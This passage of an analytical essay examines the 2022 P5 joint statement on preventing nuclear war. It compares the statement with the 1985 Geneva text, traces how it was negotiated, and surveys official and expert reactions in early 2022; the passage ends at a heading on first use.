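# The 2022 joint statement by the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states on preventing nuclear war

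## What the statement says and how it compares with the 1985 text

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Xi Jinping, Emmanuel Macron, Vladimir Putin, Boris Johnson and Joe Biden) issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. There was no summit or signing ceremony, and their governments posted the text on their websites (Euronews, 2022). The official American record, the White House's *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022), carries a note that no original was available to check it against. The statement's best-known sentence is "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on that sentence in Geneva in 1985, but the five states had never affirmed it together before 2022.

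The five states have a special standing under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and which 191 countries have joined, according to the American Security Project. The treaty forbids its other members to develop nuclear weapons. NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* explains that the five are exempt because they had tested such weapons before the treaty was negotiated in 1968. Diplomats call them the nuclear-weapon states, or the P5, because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. India, Israel and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, but they never joined the treaty, and the term "nuclear-weapon states" does not cover them.

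In return for the exemption, the five must comply with Article VI of the NPT, which obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Knox (2022), in *UN Security Council Members Pledge to Avoid Nuclear War*, describes the exchange as a grand bargain in which most states forgo the weapons, and the five pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. The parties normally meet every five years at a Review Conference to judge how well everyone is keeping to the bargain. The five timed their statement for the eve of one such conference, which the pandemic had already delayed twice.

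A state with a no-first-use policy pledges to use nuclear weapons only after suffering a nuclear attack. China has made that pledge since 1964, with no exceptions, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. The other four states keep the option of using nuclear weapons first.

### The clauses

The verbs in the statement's eleven sentences are a fair guide to how strong its commitments are. In the UK government's *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, the leaders "consider", "affirm", "believe", "reaffirm", "reiterate", "intend" and "are resolved", but the word "will" does not appear.

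The leaders begin by putting two duties ahead of all others, avoiding "war between Nuclear-Weapon States" and reducing strategic risks. Reducing strategic risks means making nuclear war through crisis, accident or misreading less likely, without necessarily cutting arsenals. The sentence doesn't commit anyone to a particular act. The Russian PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* takes the first duty to cover any war between such states, conventional or nuclear, which seems right because the word "war" is unqualified. The duty doesn't cover an attack by one of the five on a country without nuclear weapons. Unless two of the five go to war, which would be an obvious failure, an outsider can't tell whether a government really ranks avoiding war first.

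The statement then repeats the Reagan-Gorbachev formula. The first half expresses a belief about how a nuclear war would end, and the second sets an impersonal rule. The leaders affirm that nobody must fight a nuclear war, but do not add that they themselves will refrain from using the weapons. Euronews noted a slight difference in the Russian version, which says a nuclear war should never be "started". Read strictly, that wording does not rule out retaliation, as a ban on fighting would. This difference deserves little weight, because the Russian wording was not new. Gittings (2022), in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, quotes an English version of a June 2021 statement by Putin and Xi in which nuclear war "should never be unleashed".

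After the formula, the leaders affirm that nuclear weapons, while they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". This again states a belief, here about what the weapons are for, and it is the sentence in the document most open to interpretation. It neither defines aggression nor requires it to be nuclear. Kimball (2022), in *On Nuclear Weapons, Actions Belie Reassuring Words*, objected that such broad language suggests the five might also use nuclear weapons to "defend" themselves against non-nuclear threats.

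Russia's published doctrine supports his point. CNA, a US research organisation, translated the version in force when the leaders issued their statement as *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020). Paragraph 4 describes Russia's nuclear deterrence policy as defensive. Paragraph 17 allows a nuclear response to "aggression" carried out "with the use of conventional weapons" that threatens the survival of the Russian state. Paragraph 19 also allows for a nuclear response to enemy action, nuclear or not, against critical state or military sites whose loss could disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. So if a conventional army threatened to destroy the Russian state and Russia answered with a nuclear strike, Russian officials could call the strike a defensive response to aggression without contradicting the five leaders' sentence.

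The doctrine shows how Russia uses the word, but not that Russian negotiators put it into the joint statement for that reason. Russia is also not the only state with an interest in it. NATO has kept the option of first use for 70 years, as SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, pointed out. A Chinese official, whose country has a no-first-use policy, and a NATO official, whose alliance does not, could both accept the sentence as it stands. Experts who argued in the following weeks that the formula implies no first use had to reconcile that reading with this sentence. Gittings thought the two sentences were hard to reconcile in any case, because if a nuclear war must never be fought, the deterrent threat is either a bluff or a threat to fight one anyway.

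The clauses on treaties mostly repeat existing positions. The leaders "believe strongly" that the further spread of nuclear weapons must stop. That has been a purpose of the NPT since 1968, and the sentence adds nothing to the five states' duties under the treaty. The leaders also emphasise "the importance of preserving and complying with" their arms control agreements, but name only the NPT. Compliance with a particular agreement may well be verifiable, but through that agreement's own rules rather than the statement.

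The leaders quote Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gittings noticed that their wording was fuller than the five foreign ministers' March 2020 text, which mentioned disarmament negotiations but left out the treaty's words on "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date". Restoring those words has some value as a signal but adds no legal obligation, because Article VI had bound all five states since they joined the treaty. Outsiders can see whether negotiations are taking place, but "good faith" is hard to measure and "an early date" had been undefined for half a century. Kimball complained that such reaffirmations are hardly credible without deadlines for specific steps.

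The part of the statement closest to a new commitment concerns accidents and loss of control. Each of the five states intends "to maintain and further strengthen our national measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use". Neither the 1985 text nor the five states' joint statement of 2000 contains such a clause. Each state alone is responsible for carrying it out. The leaders did not describe the measures or offer any way for others to learn whether the states had strengthened them.

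In the last paragraph the leaders express a "desire" to create conditions more favourable to disarmament, and an intention to "continue seeking" diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontation and prevent an arms race. By saying "continue", they present this as existing practice. SIPRI commented that it was rather late to prevent an arms race, because the five were already in one. The leaders close by resolving to pursue "constructive dialogue", without giving a date, a forum or an agenda. Their officials already had a forum of sorts in what has become known as the P5 process, a series of occasional meetings that began with a conference in London in 2009. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the communiqué from that conference.

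### De-targeting

The leaders declare, in a promise that looks like a statement of fact, that "none of our nuclear weapons are targeted at each other" or at any third country. They present this promise as a repetition, and its history is easy to trace.

The de-targeting pledge dates from 14 January 1994, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would de-target their strategic missiles by 30 May. Under their declaration, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting*, the two countries would no longer operate nuclear forces "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". Britain and Russia made a similar agreement that February, China and Russia later that year, and the United States and China in June 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*. The five states then made the pledge together at the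 2000 Review Conference. The 2022 statement repeats almost word for word the pledge in paragraph 10 of their 2000 statement, circulated by de La Fortelle, Sha and colleagues (2000) in *Letter dated 1 May 2000*, that "none of our nuclear weapons are targeted at any State".

De-targeting is a modest physical change. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told a US congressional subcommittee that the Russian military had put its intercontinental missiles on a "zero flight plan", a setting with no destination, but that each missile kept several wartime targets in its memory. A single order from Moscow over a computer network could restore those targets in about ten seconds. A missile launched by accident or without authority would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. American missiles could return to Russian targets just as quickly, Blair said,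 although one launched by mistake would fall into the ocean. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American missile types held no targeting data, and the older Minuteman III was aimed at open sea.

The 1994 agreement had no provision for verification, and it is hard to see what one could have achieved. A missile's aim is a computer setting, so even if an inspector could confirm it, it could be changed a minute later. This also makes the pledge useless in a crisis. A government that feared attack would have every reason to reload its targets and could do so in less time than a phone call takes, and its adversary would probably see no sign of it.

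While the negotiations were still going on, some American officials told the Associated Press that the result would be mostly symbolic (Roanoke Times, 1993). The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* recounts that in May 1997 Yeltsin announced Russia would remove the warheads from missiles targeted at NATO countries, and that his aides quickly said he had only meant de-targeting. Removing warheads would have been a stronger measure, because putting a warhead back on a missile takes much longer than retargeting it.

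Supporters of de-targeting valued the pledge as a sign of better relations and as protection if a missile flew by accident, and they did not really dispute how quickly it could be reversed. By Blair's account, the pledge would protect against an accidental launch of American missiles but not of Russian ones. His account was 25 years old by 2022 and the five states have replaced some of those weapons since, so his figure of ten seconds may no longer be right for any of them. But the leaders in 2022 did not provide a means of checking the pledge either.

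### The Geneva statement of 1985

Reagan had been using the formula for years before he met Gorbachev. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019), dates its first use to November 1983, when Reagan told the Japanese parliament that a nuclear war "can never be won" and must never be fought. But the exact sentence of 1985 appears in Reagan's radio address of 17 April 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). In that address he told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them, but he rejected their proposal for a freeze on nuclear arsenals, saying it would perpetuate a Soviet advantage, and argued that the United States had to modernise its forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, his administration's planners privately went on working out how to fight a long nuclear war.

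The same eleven words accompanied a military build-up in 1982 and came before deep reductions a few years later, which should limit what anyone reads into them in 2022. The text shows what the governments promised and how precisely. Judging whether they meant it, and whether it changed anything, requires accounts from the people who negotiated it and evidence of what the governments did next.

The sentence appeared in the 1985 Geneva joint statement, which covered subjects ranging from arms control to consulates, cancer research and nuclear fusion (Reagan Library, 1985). Rozanne Ridgway of the State Department and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry negotiated that statement through the night of 20 November, finishing at about six in the morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The table compares the security passages of the 1985 and 2022 statements.

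| Subject | Geneva, 21 November 1985 | 3 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| War between the parties | Prevent any war, "whether nuclear or conventional" | Avoid "war between Nuclear-Weapon States" |
| Military superiority | "They will not seek to achieve military superiority" | Absent |
| Arms race | Prevent one in space and "terminate it on earth" | "prevent an arms race that would benefit none and endanger all" |
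| Reductions | Faster talks; the principle of 50% cuts; the idea of an interim deal on intermediate-range missiles | No figure, weapon type or negotiation |
| Verification | Negotiators to agree effective measures as part of the treaties | Only in the words taken from Article VI, "international control" |
| Accident and misreading | Experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk | "National measures" by each state |
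| Further contact | Return visits by both leaders; regular meetings of foreign ministers | "Constructive dialogue", undated |

The omission of the 1985 line on superiority is probably the most telling. Reagan and Gorbachev concluded from their formula that if neither side could win, neither would try to get ahead. That promise was no easier to verify than de-targeting, since it concerned what each side was seeking, but it tied the formula to the size of arsenals. The five leaders of 2022 made no such connection. The two texts also differ on whether an arms race existed. Reagan and Gorbachev spoke of ending one, while the leaders in 2022 spoke of one that "would" do harm.

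The five governments were much more specific in their joint statement of 2000 than in the 2022 one. In the 23 paragraphs of the earlier text, they backed the treaty banning nuclear tests, called for immediate negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and looked forward to a further US-Russian treaty on strategic arms. They also undertook to place fissile material they no longer needed for defence under international verification. Diplomats wrote that text for a conference, and heads of government may be warier of detail. Relations among the five were also better then.

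SIPRI described the 2022 statement as "noticeably free of any concrete commitments or practical proposals" and the 1985 Geneva statement as full of them. This is fair, though several of the Geneva commitments were loose. The two sides agreed to "accelerate" talks, endorsed 50% cuts only as a principle "appropriately applied", and called an agreement on intermediate-range missiles an "idea".

They were, however, loose commitments attached to an active negotiation. The two governments had agreed on its aims on 8 January 1985, ten months before the summit. At their next meeting, in Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons but did not agree to do so. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, and steep cuts in the two arsenals followed. It is impossible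 to say how much of this the Geneva sentence brought about, because the talks were under way before the two leaders agreed on it. In January 2022 the nearest equivalent was a dialogue on strategic stability between two of the five states, the United States and Russia. Kimball noted that they had not yet begun negotiating a successor to New START, the 2010 treaty limiting their deployed strategic weapons.

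## How the statement was negotiated

The five governments negotiated in private. The public record consists of a few documents and interviews in which officials, mostly Russian and Chinese, described their own side's part. The documents establish dates and wording. The officials also discuss motives, often those of other governments, and their accounts are least reliable on this subject.

### Russia's draft of 2018

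The effort began as a Russian proposal to the United States alone. On 18 October 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, suggested in an interview with French-language media that the two countries reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war, the Russian state news agency TASS reported. He objected to the American nuclear doctrine published that February, which called for new low-yield warheads. He saw these as weapons for fighting a war rather than deterring one.

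That same month Russia gave Washington a draft statement for the two presidents to issue. The Russian newspaper Kommersant made its existence public in April 2019. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Ignored Russia's Nuclear War Prevention Pact* (2019) quotes the draft's main sentence from Kommersant: "Nuclear war cannot be won and it must never be unleashed". According to TASS's *Press review*, the draft would also have committed the two countries to take measures against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The five leaders made a similar promise in 2022.

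Russian officials have described the American response in three ways. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in April 2019 that Washington had in effect left the proposal unanswered. In June the deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the Americans had rejected it because they wanted to spread the idea that a nuclear war could be won (TASS's *US' speculation about limited nuclear war is dangerous practice*). In December an unnamed foreign ministry source complained of "lame excuses" (TASS's *Russia ready to consider US nuclear disarmament proposals*, 2019). All three accounts could describe the same polite evasion, but none of the three speakers quoted an American.

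When Kommersant asked about the silence, a spokeswoman for the US embassy in Moscow said Washington supported arms control with partners who honoured their commitments. She was probably referring to the INF Treaty, which the United States was leaving because, it said, Russia had broken it. If so, the administration was at least as reluctant to sign with Russia as it was to endorse the sentence itself.

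Christopher Ford, who was in charge of non-proliferation at the State Department in those years, objected to the sentence itself, but only much later and in his own name. Ford (2025), in *Nuclear Doctrines and Prospects for P5 Dialogue*, argued that deterrence needs "at least some chance" that a state will use its weapons, because an adversary who believed that they literally "must never" be used would have nothing to fear from them. He would have added a clarification that the formula expresses a hope and does not weaken deterrence. His remarks are not evidence of what Washington told Moscow in 2018, but they show that an American official could dislike the formula for a reason other than the motive Ryabkov suggested, a belief that a nuclear war can be won.

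### From two states to five

A five-power version needed a working forum, and the five hardly had one for two years. Hoell and Persbo (2020) recount in *Overcoming disunity*, a history of the P5 process, that relations had become so poor that France did not host the conference planned for 2017 and Russia held no formal one in 2018. China took over as coordinator in July 2018 and brought the five to Beijing on 30 January 2019. The Russian researcher Semenov writes in *Dialogue on Nuclear Nonproliferation under Trump Administration* that they agreed on a work plan there, but not on a joint statement.

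On 5 March 2020, the 50th anniversary of the NPT's entry into force, Kommersant asked Ryabkov about a five-power statement. His answers, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov's interview with Kommersant, March 5, 2020* (2020), are probably the best evidence about the early stage of the talks, because he gave them before there was any success to take credit for. "We are working on this," he said, and he described proposals about the wording of the earlier bilateral text. That suggests the five were working from Russia's draft, or from something close to it. He complained that some countries wanted to "water down" the formula and that Washington did not seem to accept it.

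Ryabkov also wanted the five to add that modern technology made nuclear war more dangerous than ever. The leaders left that out in 2022 and wrote only that nuclear use "would have far-reaching consequences". But they kept the 1985 wording of the formula itself.

That March the five foreign ministers issued a joint statement for the NPT's anniversary. They praised the treaty as a "wise investment" by their Cold War predecessors and promised to preserve it for future generations. The statement can't have included the formula if SIPRI is right that all five had never affirmed it together before 2022. In October 2020 the five agreed on another joint text at the United Nations, again mostly about the NPT, which Semenov considered largely symbolic. By then the United States and China were quarrelling over an American proposal that China join arms control talks with Russia. The pandemic had also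 postponed the Review Conference, which was due to open on 27 April 2020 and was the deadline Ryabkov had been working towards.

The deadlock eased once Joe Biden became president. Within days of taking office, he agreed to extend New START, and on 16 June 2021 he and Putin reaffirmed the formula in a joint statement on strategic stability at their summit in Geneva. Putin and Xi Jinping did the same on 28 June, in a statement marking the 20th anniversary of their countries' friendship treaty. Of the five leaders, only those of Britain and France had not yet joined such a statement. According to the PIR Center, Ryabkov said after Geneva that Russia now hoped for a similar statement from all five.

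### The British and French objections

Britain and France seldom defended their reservations in public, and outsiders know of them largely through people who were pressing the two governments to sign. Meier (2021), in *Why non-nuclear weapon states attach importance to a P5 affirmation*, reported that British and French officials and experts argued in private that endorsing the formula would weaken the credibility of their deterrents, or that it would be meaningless because nobody could trust Russia and China to mean it. The European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based group that published Meier's commentary and campaigned for the statement, heard similar objections from diplomats. The ELN's *Impact case study* reports that some called the formula self-evident and others said it would constrain nuclear policy unnecessarily.

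Ford later made the same argument about credibility in public, but it may matter more for a small nuclear power. Britain and France can't hope to prevail in a long nuclear exchange with Russia. In Meier's account, they can "win" only if they convince an opponent, before or during a war, that they are ready to escalate to nuclear weapons, so that the opponent backs down. A leader who declares that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war gives the opponent a reason to doubt that they are ready.

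The complaints that the formula was dangerous and that it was worthless seem to conflict, but they fit together if British and French officials expected parliaments, allies and adversaries to hold them to the words, while nobody could do the same to Moscow or Beijing. That would be a reasonable worry for a democracy, though Meier does not report anyone saying this.

Meier's reply, written from the standpoint of states without nuclear weapons, conceded that the formula is trivial if taken literally. He thought Britain and France could easily accept its second half, "must never be fought", since they had already undertaken in the NPT to make every effort to avert the danger of nuclear war. The obstacle was the first half, "cannot be won". For most non-nuclear states, he argued, the idea of winning with nuclear weapons is itself irresponsible, because an exchange between two nuclear powers could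 spread to everyone else. Using the weapons to compel others would also abuse the special status the treaty gives the five.

Meier also expected practical benefits. If the five could not agree that a nuclear war is unwinnable, China and India would have an excuse to drop their no-first-use policies. If they did agree, governments would find it harder to justify new weapons designed for fighting such a war, and the five might move on to more serious talks about risk, which France seemed to want. He suspected that the nuclear-weapon states had an unspoken fear that if they agreed to this sentence, others would demand much larger concessions.

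This doesn't really rebut the argument about credibility. Meier accepted that British and French deterrence relies on a threat to escalate, but objected to it. Officials in London who thought the threat kept the peace had no reason to be persuaded by other countries' dislike of it. His political argument was stronger, because Britain and France were now the only two holding out, a month before a conference at which the other parties would judge all five.

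### Paris and the working paper

On 2 December 2021, the day after Meier's commentary appeared, officials of the five states began a two-day conference in Paris, chaired by France. According to a French speech to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body in Geneva, the five produced a declaration on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and a second edition of their glossary of nuclear terms, and talked with non-nuclear states and civil society. They also adopted a joint communiqué, which the French speaker said was the first in many years. The United Nations (2023) has posted the speech as practice material for interpreters.

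The P5 submitted a working paper, *Strategic risk reduction* (2021), to the Review Conference on 7 December. It is the last public document before the leaders' statement and shows what officials had agreed by then. The five states accepted a responsibility to reduce the risk of "armed conflict between nuclear powers", which the leaders later made the first duty in their own statement. They declared that they did not target their weapons at one another or at any other state's territory. They also agreed that a working group of military and diplomatic experts on doctrines and risk reduction would continue after the conference.

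The four-page paper does not include the Reagan-Gorbachev formula. The closest the five came was to describe "political statements promoting restraint and reassurance", including group statements, as one way they reduce risk. They also defended the ambiguity that the British and French were afraid of losing, writing that some strategies of nuclear deterrence are inherently ambiguous, often in order to keep an adversary uncertain.

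Officials may have left the formula out because Britain and France still objected, or because they were saving it for their leaders. Other evidence favours the first explanation. Meier still counted both countries as opposed on 1 December, and the ELN thought it worth sending President Macron a private letter that month. Both governments therefore probably agreed in December, within a few weeks of publication.

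It is not clear why Britain and France agreed. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said only that they "came on board" after the Americans. The ELN credits persuasion, including its own, but does not report how either government replied. Straight after the formula, the leaders affirm that nuclear weapons should "deter aggression, and prevent war", which is close to the clarification that Ford wanted. Britain and France may have agreed because this sentence allowed their ministers to sign the formula and still tell allies that deterrence was unchanged. France had chaired the Paris meeting, and may also not have wanted to arrive in New York as one of the two states that had blocked the statement. Both explanations are inferences from the statement's wording and the timing of events.

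### Rival claims of authorship

On the day the statement was published, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said the five states had drawn it up "on our initiative and with the most active participation of Russian representatives". TASS reported her remarks in *Joint statement of five nuclear powers' leaders initiated by Russia*.

The same evening, a Chinese vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, credited his own country with a "strong leading role", in the unofficial translation in Pekingnology's *Joint statement from five nuclear-weapon states on preventing nuclear war* (2022). At a briefing the next day, Fu said that China had nudged the others towards the formula and pushed for the clause on de-targeting, according to the summary in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry Fu* (2022). The ministry still attributed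 the statement to China's "active efforts" in a document of April 2026.

Fu gave the fullest account of any participant to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, in its *Transcript* (2022). He said the text had taken at least two years of hard work. By his account, China was the first to respond when non-nuclear states asked the five to reaffirm the formula, and it included the formula in its national report for the Review Conference. He said the Trump administration was not interested, Russia was "very positive", the United States agreed under Biden, and Britain and France came last.

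Much of this is compatible with the Russian account. Russia could have written the first draft for two presidents while China pressed for a statement by all five. The ELN, which had no stake in the contest between Moscow and Beijing, credits China with calling for a five-power statement for several years and notes Russia's claim to have approached Trump in 2018. Fu's figure of two years is also consistent with Ryabkov's interview of March 2020. But Fu was wrong to say that China had been the only one of the five to repeat the principle in public during the Trump years, because Lavrov did so in October 2018 in his interview with RT France, Paris Match and Le Figaro.

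China's claim about de-targeting is plausible, but including the pledge can't have taken much persuasion, since all five states had made it in 2000 and repeated it in the working paper. Russia's claim about the drafting has better support. The 2018 draft already contained the formula and the promise on accidental use, and Ryabkov described talks over wording that started from Russia's text.

Each government also had something to gain from taking credit for the statement. American officials were accusing China of a rapid nuclear build-up. In the same interview, Fu denied this and called the American proposal for three-way arms talks "a ruse or hoax". Zakharova read the statement as supporting several Russian positions. She expected it to help shape future limits on "offensive and defensive arms in their interconnection". Moscow uses this phrase for its wish to limit American missile defences,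 which the statement doesn't mention.

The ELN took no part in the drafting, so its claim to credit rests on its advocacy. It had access through its chair, Des Browne, who had proposed the P5 process in 2008 as Britain's defence secretary. In June 2021 it joined other groups in calling on all five states to affirm the formula. In December it sent Macron the letter, signed by members from across Europe, and ran a video campaign that included the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu. The ELN's director, Adam Thomson, wrote that this advocacy, "including your concerted efforts with the French decision-makers in December", had made a real impact.

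The idea was older than the campaign. By June 2019, the Luxembourg Forum (2019), a group of nuclear experts, had been urging Russia and the United States for several years to reaffirm the formula. Hoell (2022), in *Working paper on strategic risk reduction*, noted "with satisfaction" that the five had adopted ideas which the ELN and a French institute had discussed with officials, including a joint declaration against nuclear war. Those discussions began in June 2020, three months after Ryabkov had confirmed that a text was under negotiation, so they cannot have started the negotiations. The narrower claim that the ELN helped to persuade France could be true, but only French officials could confirm it, and an organisation that relies on grants has reason to overrate its influence.

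In listing the year's results, the French speech attributed the January statement to the leaders of "our five countries", without singling out France for credit.

### The timing

The five states had planned to publish the statement on the opening day of the Review Conference, due to begin in New York on 4 January 2022. Kimball thought they had designed it partly to create a good atmosphere at the conference. Rising COVID-19 infections in the United States then forced another postponement of the conference. According to Zakharova, the five decided not to wait because the statement was important enough to publish on its own. AFP's *World powers make rare pledge to prevent nuclear weapons spread* (2022) confirms that the conference was postponed before the statement was published.

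The statement came out a week before talks on the security guarantees that Moscow was demanding from the West. Russian officials were to meet the Americans in Geneva on 10 January, NATO on 12 January and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe on 13 January. A graduate student writing for the PIR Center on 9 January thought the leaders' promise to seek diplomatic ways of avoiding military confrontation was especially relevant to Russia with those meetings so close.

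In March 2020, long before the January 2022 talks were planned, Ryabkov had already tied the statement's release to the Review Conference, so it would be wrong to conclude that Moscow produced it for those talks. The pandemic then delayed the release until January 2022. The decision not to postpone it again was a separate one, which all five governments made knowing that the talks were days away. Any of them could have asked to wait for the new conference date.

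## How governments and experts judged it in early 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, 52 days after the leaders published their statement. Comments by governments and experts in those weeks are good evidence of how they understood the pledge, because the war had not yet influenced their views. These comments can't show whether the pledge would bind the five states, because none of them had yet had to choose between keeping it and something they wanted more.

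### The official welcomes

Governments and international officials mostly welcomed the statement but asked for more. UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded the same day through his spokesman. In *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, Dujarric (2022) wrote that Guterres looked forward to "further details about future initiatives", though the leaders had not announced any initiatives. Guterres also repeated that the only way to eliminate all nuclear risks was to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

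Germany emphatically supported the formula on 4 January and called for concrete steps towards disarmament (German Federal Foreign Office, *The Federal Foreign Office on yesterday's statement by the five permanent members*, 2022). A month later the Stockholm Initiative (2022) said much the same in nearly the same words. Sixteen non-nuclear states had launched this group in 2019 to build support for practical disarmament measures, according to Common Dreams (2022). Germany is a member, so the two texts are better counted as one judgment. Common Dreams said that by putting risk reduction among their foremost responsibilities, the leaders had met one of the group's requests, probably in response to its proposals. The group still wanted the five to consider its two working papers, on disarmament and on reducing nuclear risk.

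The New Agenda Coalition responded more coolly. Its six members, Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, have pressed the nuclear-weapon states to disarm since 1998. Coveney published their response for Ireland in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Simon Coveney on Nuclear Disarmament Coalition*. They "take note" of the joint statement, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing it. They called the Reagan-Gorbachev formula "an important signal" but worried that risk reduction with no link to disarmament would encourage "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". As an intermediate step, they suggested legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

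The coalition also objected to the leaders' wish for a "security environment more conducive to progress on disarmament". It took this to mean that disarmament must wait until security improved, and rejected any such condition. The leaders did not quite say that, but the coalition had reason to be suspicious. As Knox pointed out, the nuclear-weapon states had already cited the security environment in arguing against a treaty banning the weapons.

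Some supporters saw the statement as a base to build on. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, lead NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. Moniz and Nunn (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, called it "an important foundation" and named four things for governments to do next:

- strengthen safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon;
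- widen and deepen talks on reducing risk;
- give nuclear weapons a smaller role in national doctrines;
- cut arsenals further, starting with an American-Russian successor to New START.

The leaders had already promised to work on the first of these and had spoken of dialogue in general terms, but they had made no commitment on the other two. In a text that NTI (2022) published on 7 January, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group added that the formula mattered more as new technologies left leaders less time to decide.

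The five governments praised the statement. The US State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, called it "extraordinary", according to TASS's *US pleased with joint P5 statement* (2022). Russia's foreign ministry hoped it would lower international tension, AFP reported. France's ambassador read the whole text aloud at the Conference on Disarmament on 25 January and spoke of keeping up the momentum of recent weeks (Hwang, *Déclaration de la France en tant que coordinatrice du format P5*, 2022).

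The British parliament was the only one in which a minister had to answer questions about the statement. In the House of Lords on 12 January, recorded in Hansard (2022), Lord Hannay of Chiswick welcomed Britain's agreement, "perhaps a little belatedly", and asked for the timetable and content of further talks among the five. The foreign office minister, Lord Ahmad of Wimbledon, denied that Britain had been late and said it had been central to securing the statement, but he gave no timetable. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle said the five had left out their "unequivocal undertaking", made in earlier texts, to eliminate their arsenals. Ahmad replied that the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter.

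### What the critics objected to

Many critics contrasted the pledge with the weapons the five states were building. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association in Washington, wrote that it fell "woefully short" of the policies needed to prevent nuclear war. China was on course to double or triple its land-based strategic missiles, Britain had raised its warhead ceiling, and Russia and the United States were spending billions of dollars on forces far larger than deterrence required. Jean-Marie Collin of the French branch of ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told AFP that the declaration was "positive" but that modernisation by all five states "totally undermines it".

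Tarja Cronberg, a former member of the European Parliament, focused on the claim that the weapons serve defensive purposes. She argued in a collection of reactions from the European Leadership Network that a few hundred are enough to deter a nuclear attack, yet Russia and the United States had thousands. She also noted that the five had not signed all the protocols that would commit them not to use nuclear weapons against members of nuclear-weapon-free zones.

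Modernisation alone is weaker evidence against the formula than these critics suggest, because a government that relies on deterrence has to replace ageing missiles whether or not it means to fight a nuclear war. In openDemocracy's *The glaring problem with a recent multinational pledge against nuclear war*, Paul Rogers, a professor of peace studies, cited new Russian missiles that their commander said could evade any American defence. But a missile that can get through defences is as useful for retaliating as for attacking first. Rogers had a stronger case with weapons suited to small-scale use, such as the nuclear depth bombs that British warships carried towards the Falklands in 1982, because a navy takes such weapons to sea for use in battle. The build-up is also stronger evidence against the leaders' stated intention to prevent an arms race than against the formula.

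Knox, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the pledge "ominous rather than reassuring". About 100,000 Russian troops stood at Ukraine's border when the leaders issued it, and in the last weeks of 2021 Russia had sent nuclear-capable bombers to patrol over Belarus. She accepted that the timing was a coincidence, since such texts take months to negotiate. She was troubled that the leaders had reminded the world of a danger without offering a way out of it. Fu Cong, China's head of arms control, drew the opposite conclusion from the same tension, telling CGTN that the statement was "very timely".

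Andrey Baklitskiy, a consultant to the PIR Center, replied to the sceptics that it is banal for the five to say nuclear war is bad, but if they can't even say it, people should start worrying. The five had failed to agree on even that for about three years, so their agreement did remove one reason for alarm. His reply does not answer Knox, though, because governments can agree on the statement and still drift into a war.

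Other critics asked whom the five states were trying to impress. SIPRI thought one motive was to placate non-nuclear members of the NPT, whose frustration over disarmament might weaken support for the treaty. Rogers and Gittings both pointed to the newer, rival Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members. It took effect in January 2021, and a year later 59 states had ratified it. The five had jointly denounced it in 2018. Gittings suggested they now saw a need for "more effective propaganda" against its appeal.

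In Fu's account, the negotiations began with a request from non-nuclear states, which supports the first of these motives. The case for the second is circumstantial. The leaders did not mention the ban treaty, neither Rogers nor Gittings cited anyone who took part in the talks, and when Russia proposed the formula in 2018, it complained about American warheads. Pressure from the ban treaty may still have helped persuade the last governments to agree.

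In Deen's *World's Major Nuclear Powers Pledge to Avoid Wars*, Rebecca Johnson, ICAN's founding president, called the statement "weak and inadequate" because it ignored the ban treaty and offered no concrete disarmament. She also complained that it overlooked the four other nuclear-armed states. M. V. Ramana, a disarmament scholar in Vancouver, told Deen that the five had evidently written it for an NPT conference, which those four would not attend. He added that its reasoning also applied to a war between India and Pakistan.

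Gittings expected the statement to backfire, because any interviewer could now ask a defence minister to reconcile it with being prepared to use nuclear weapons.

### The argument over first use

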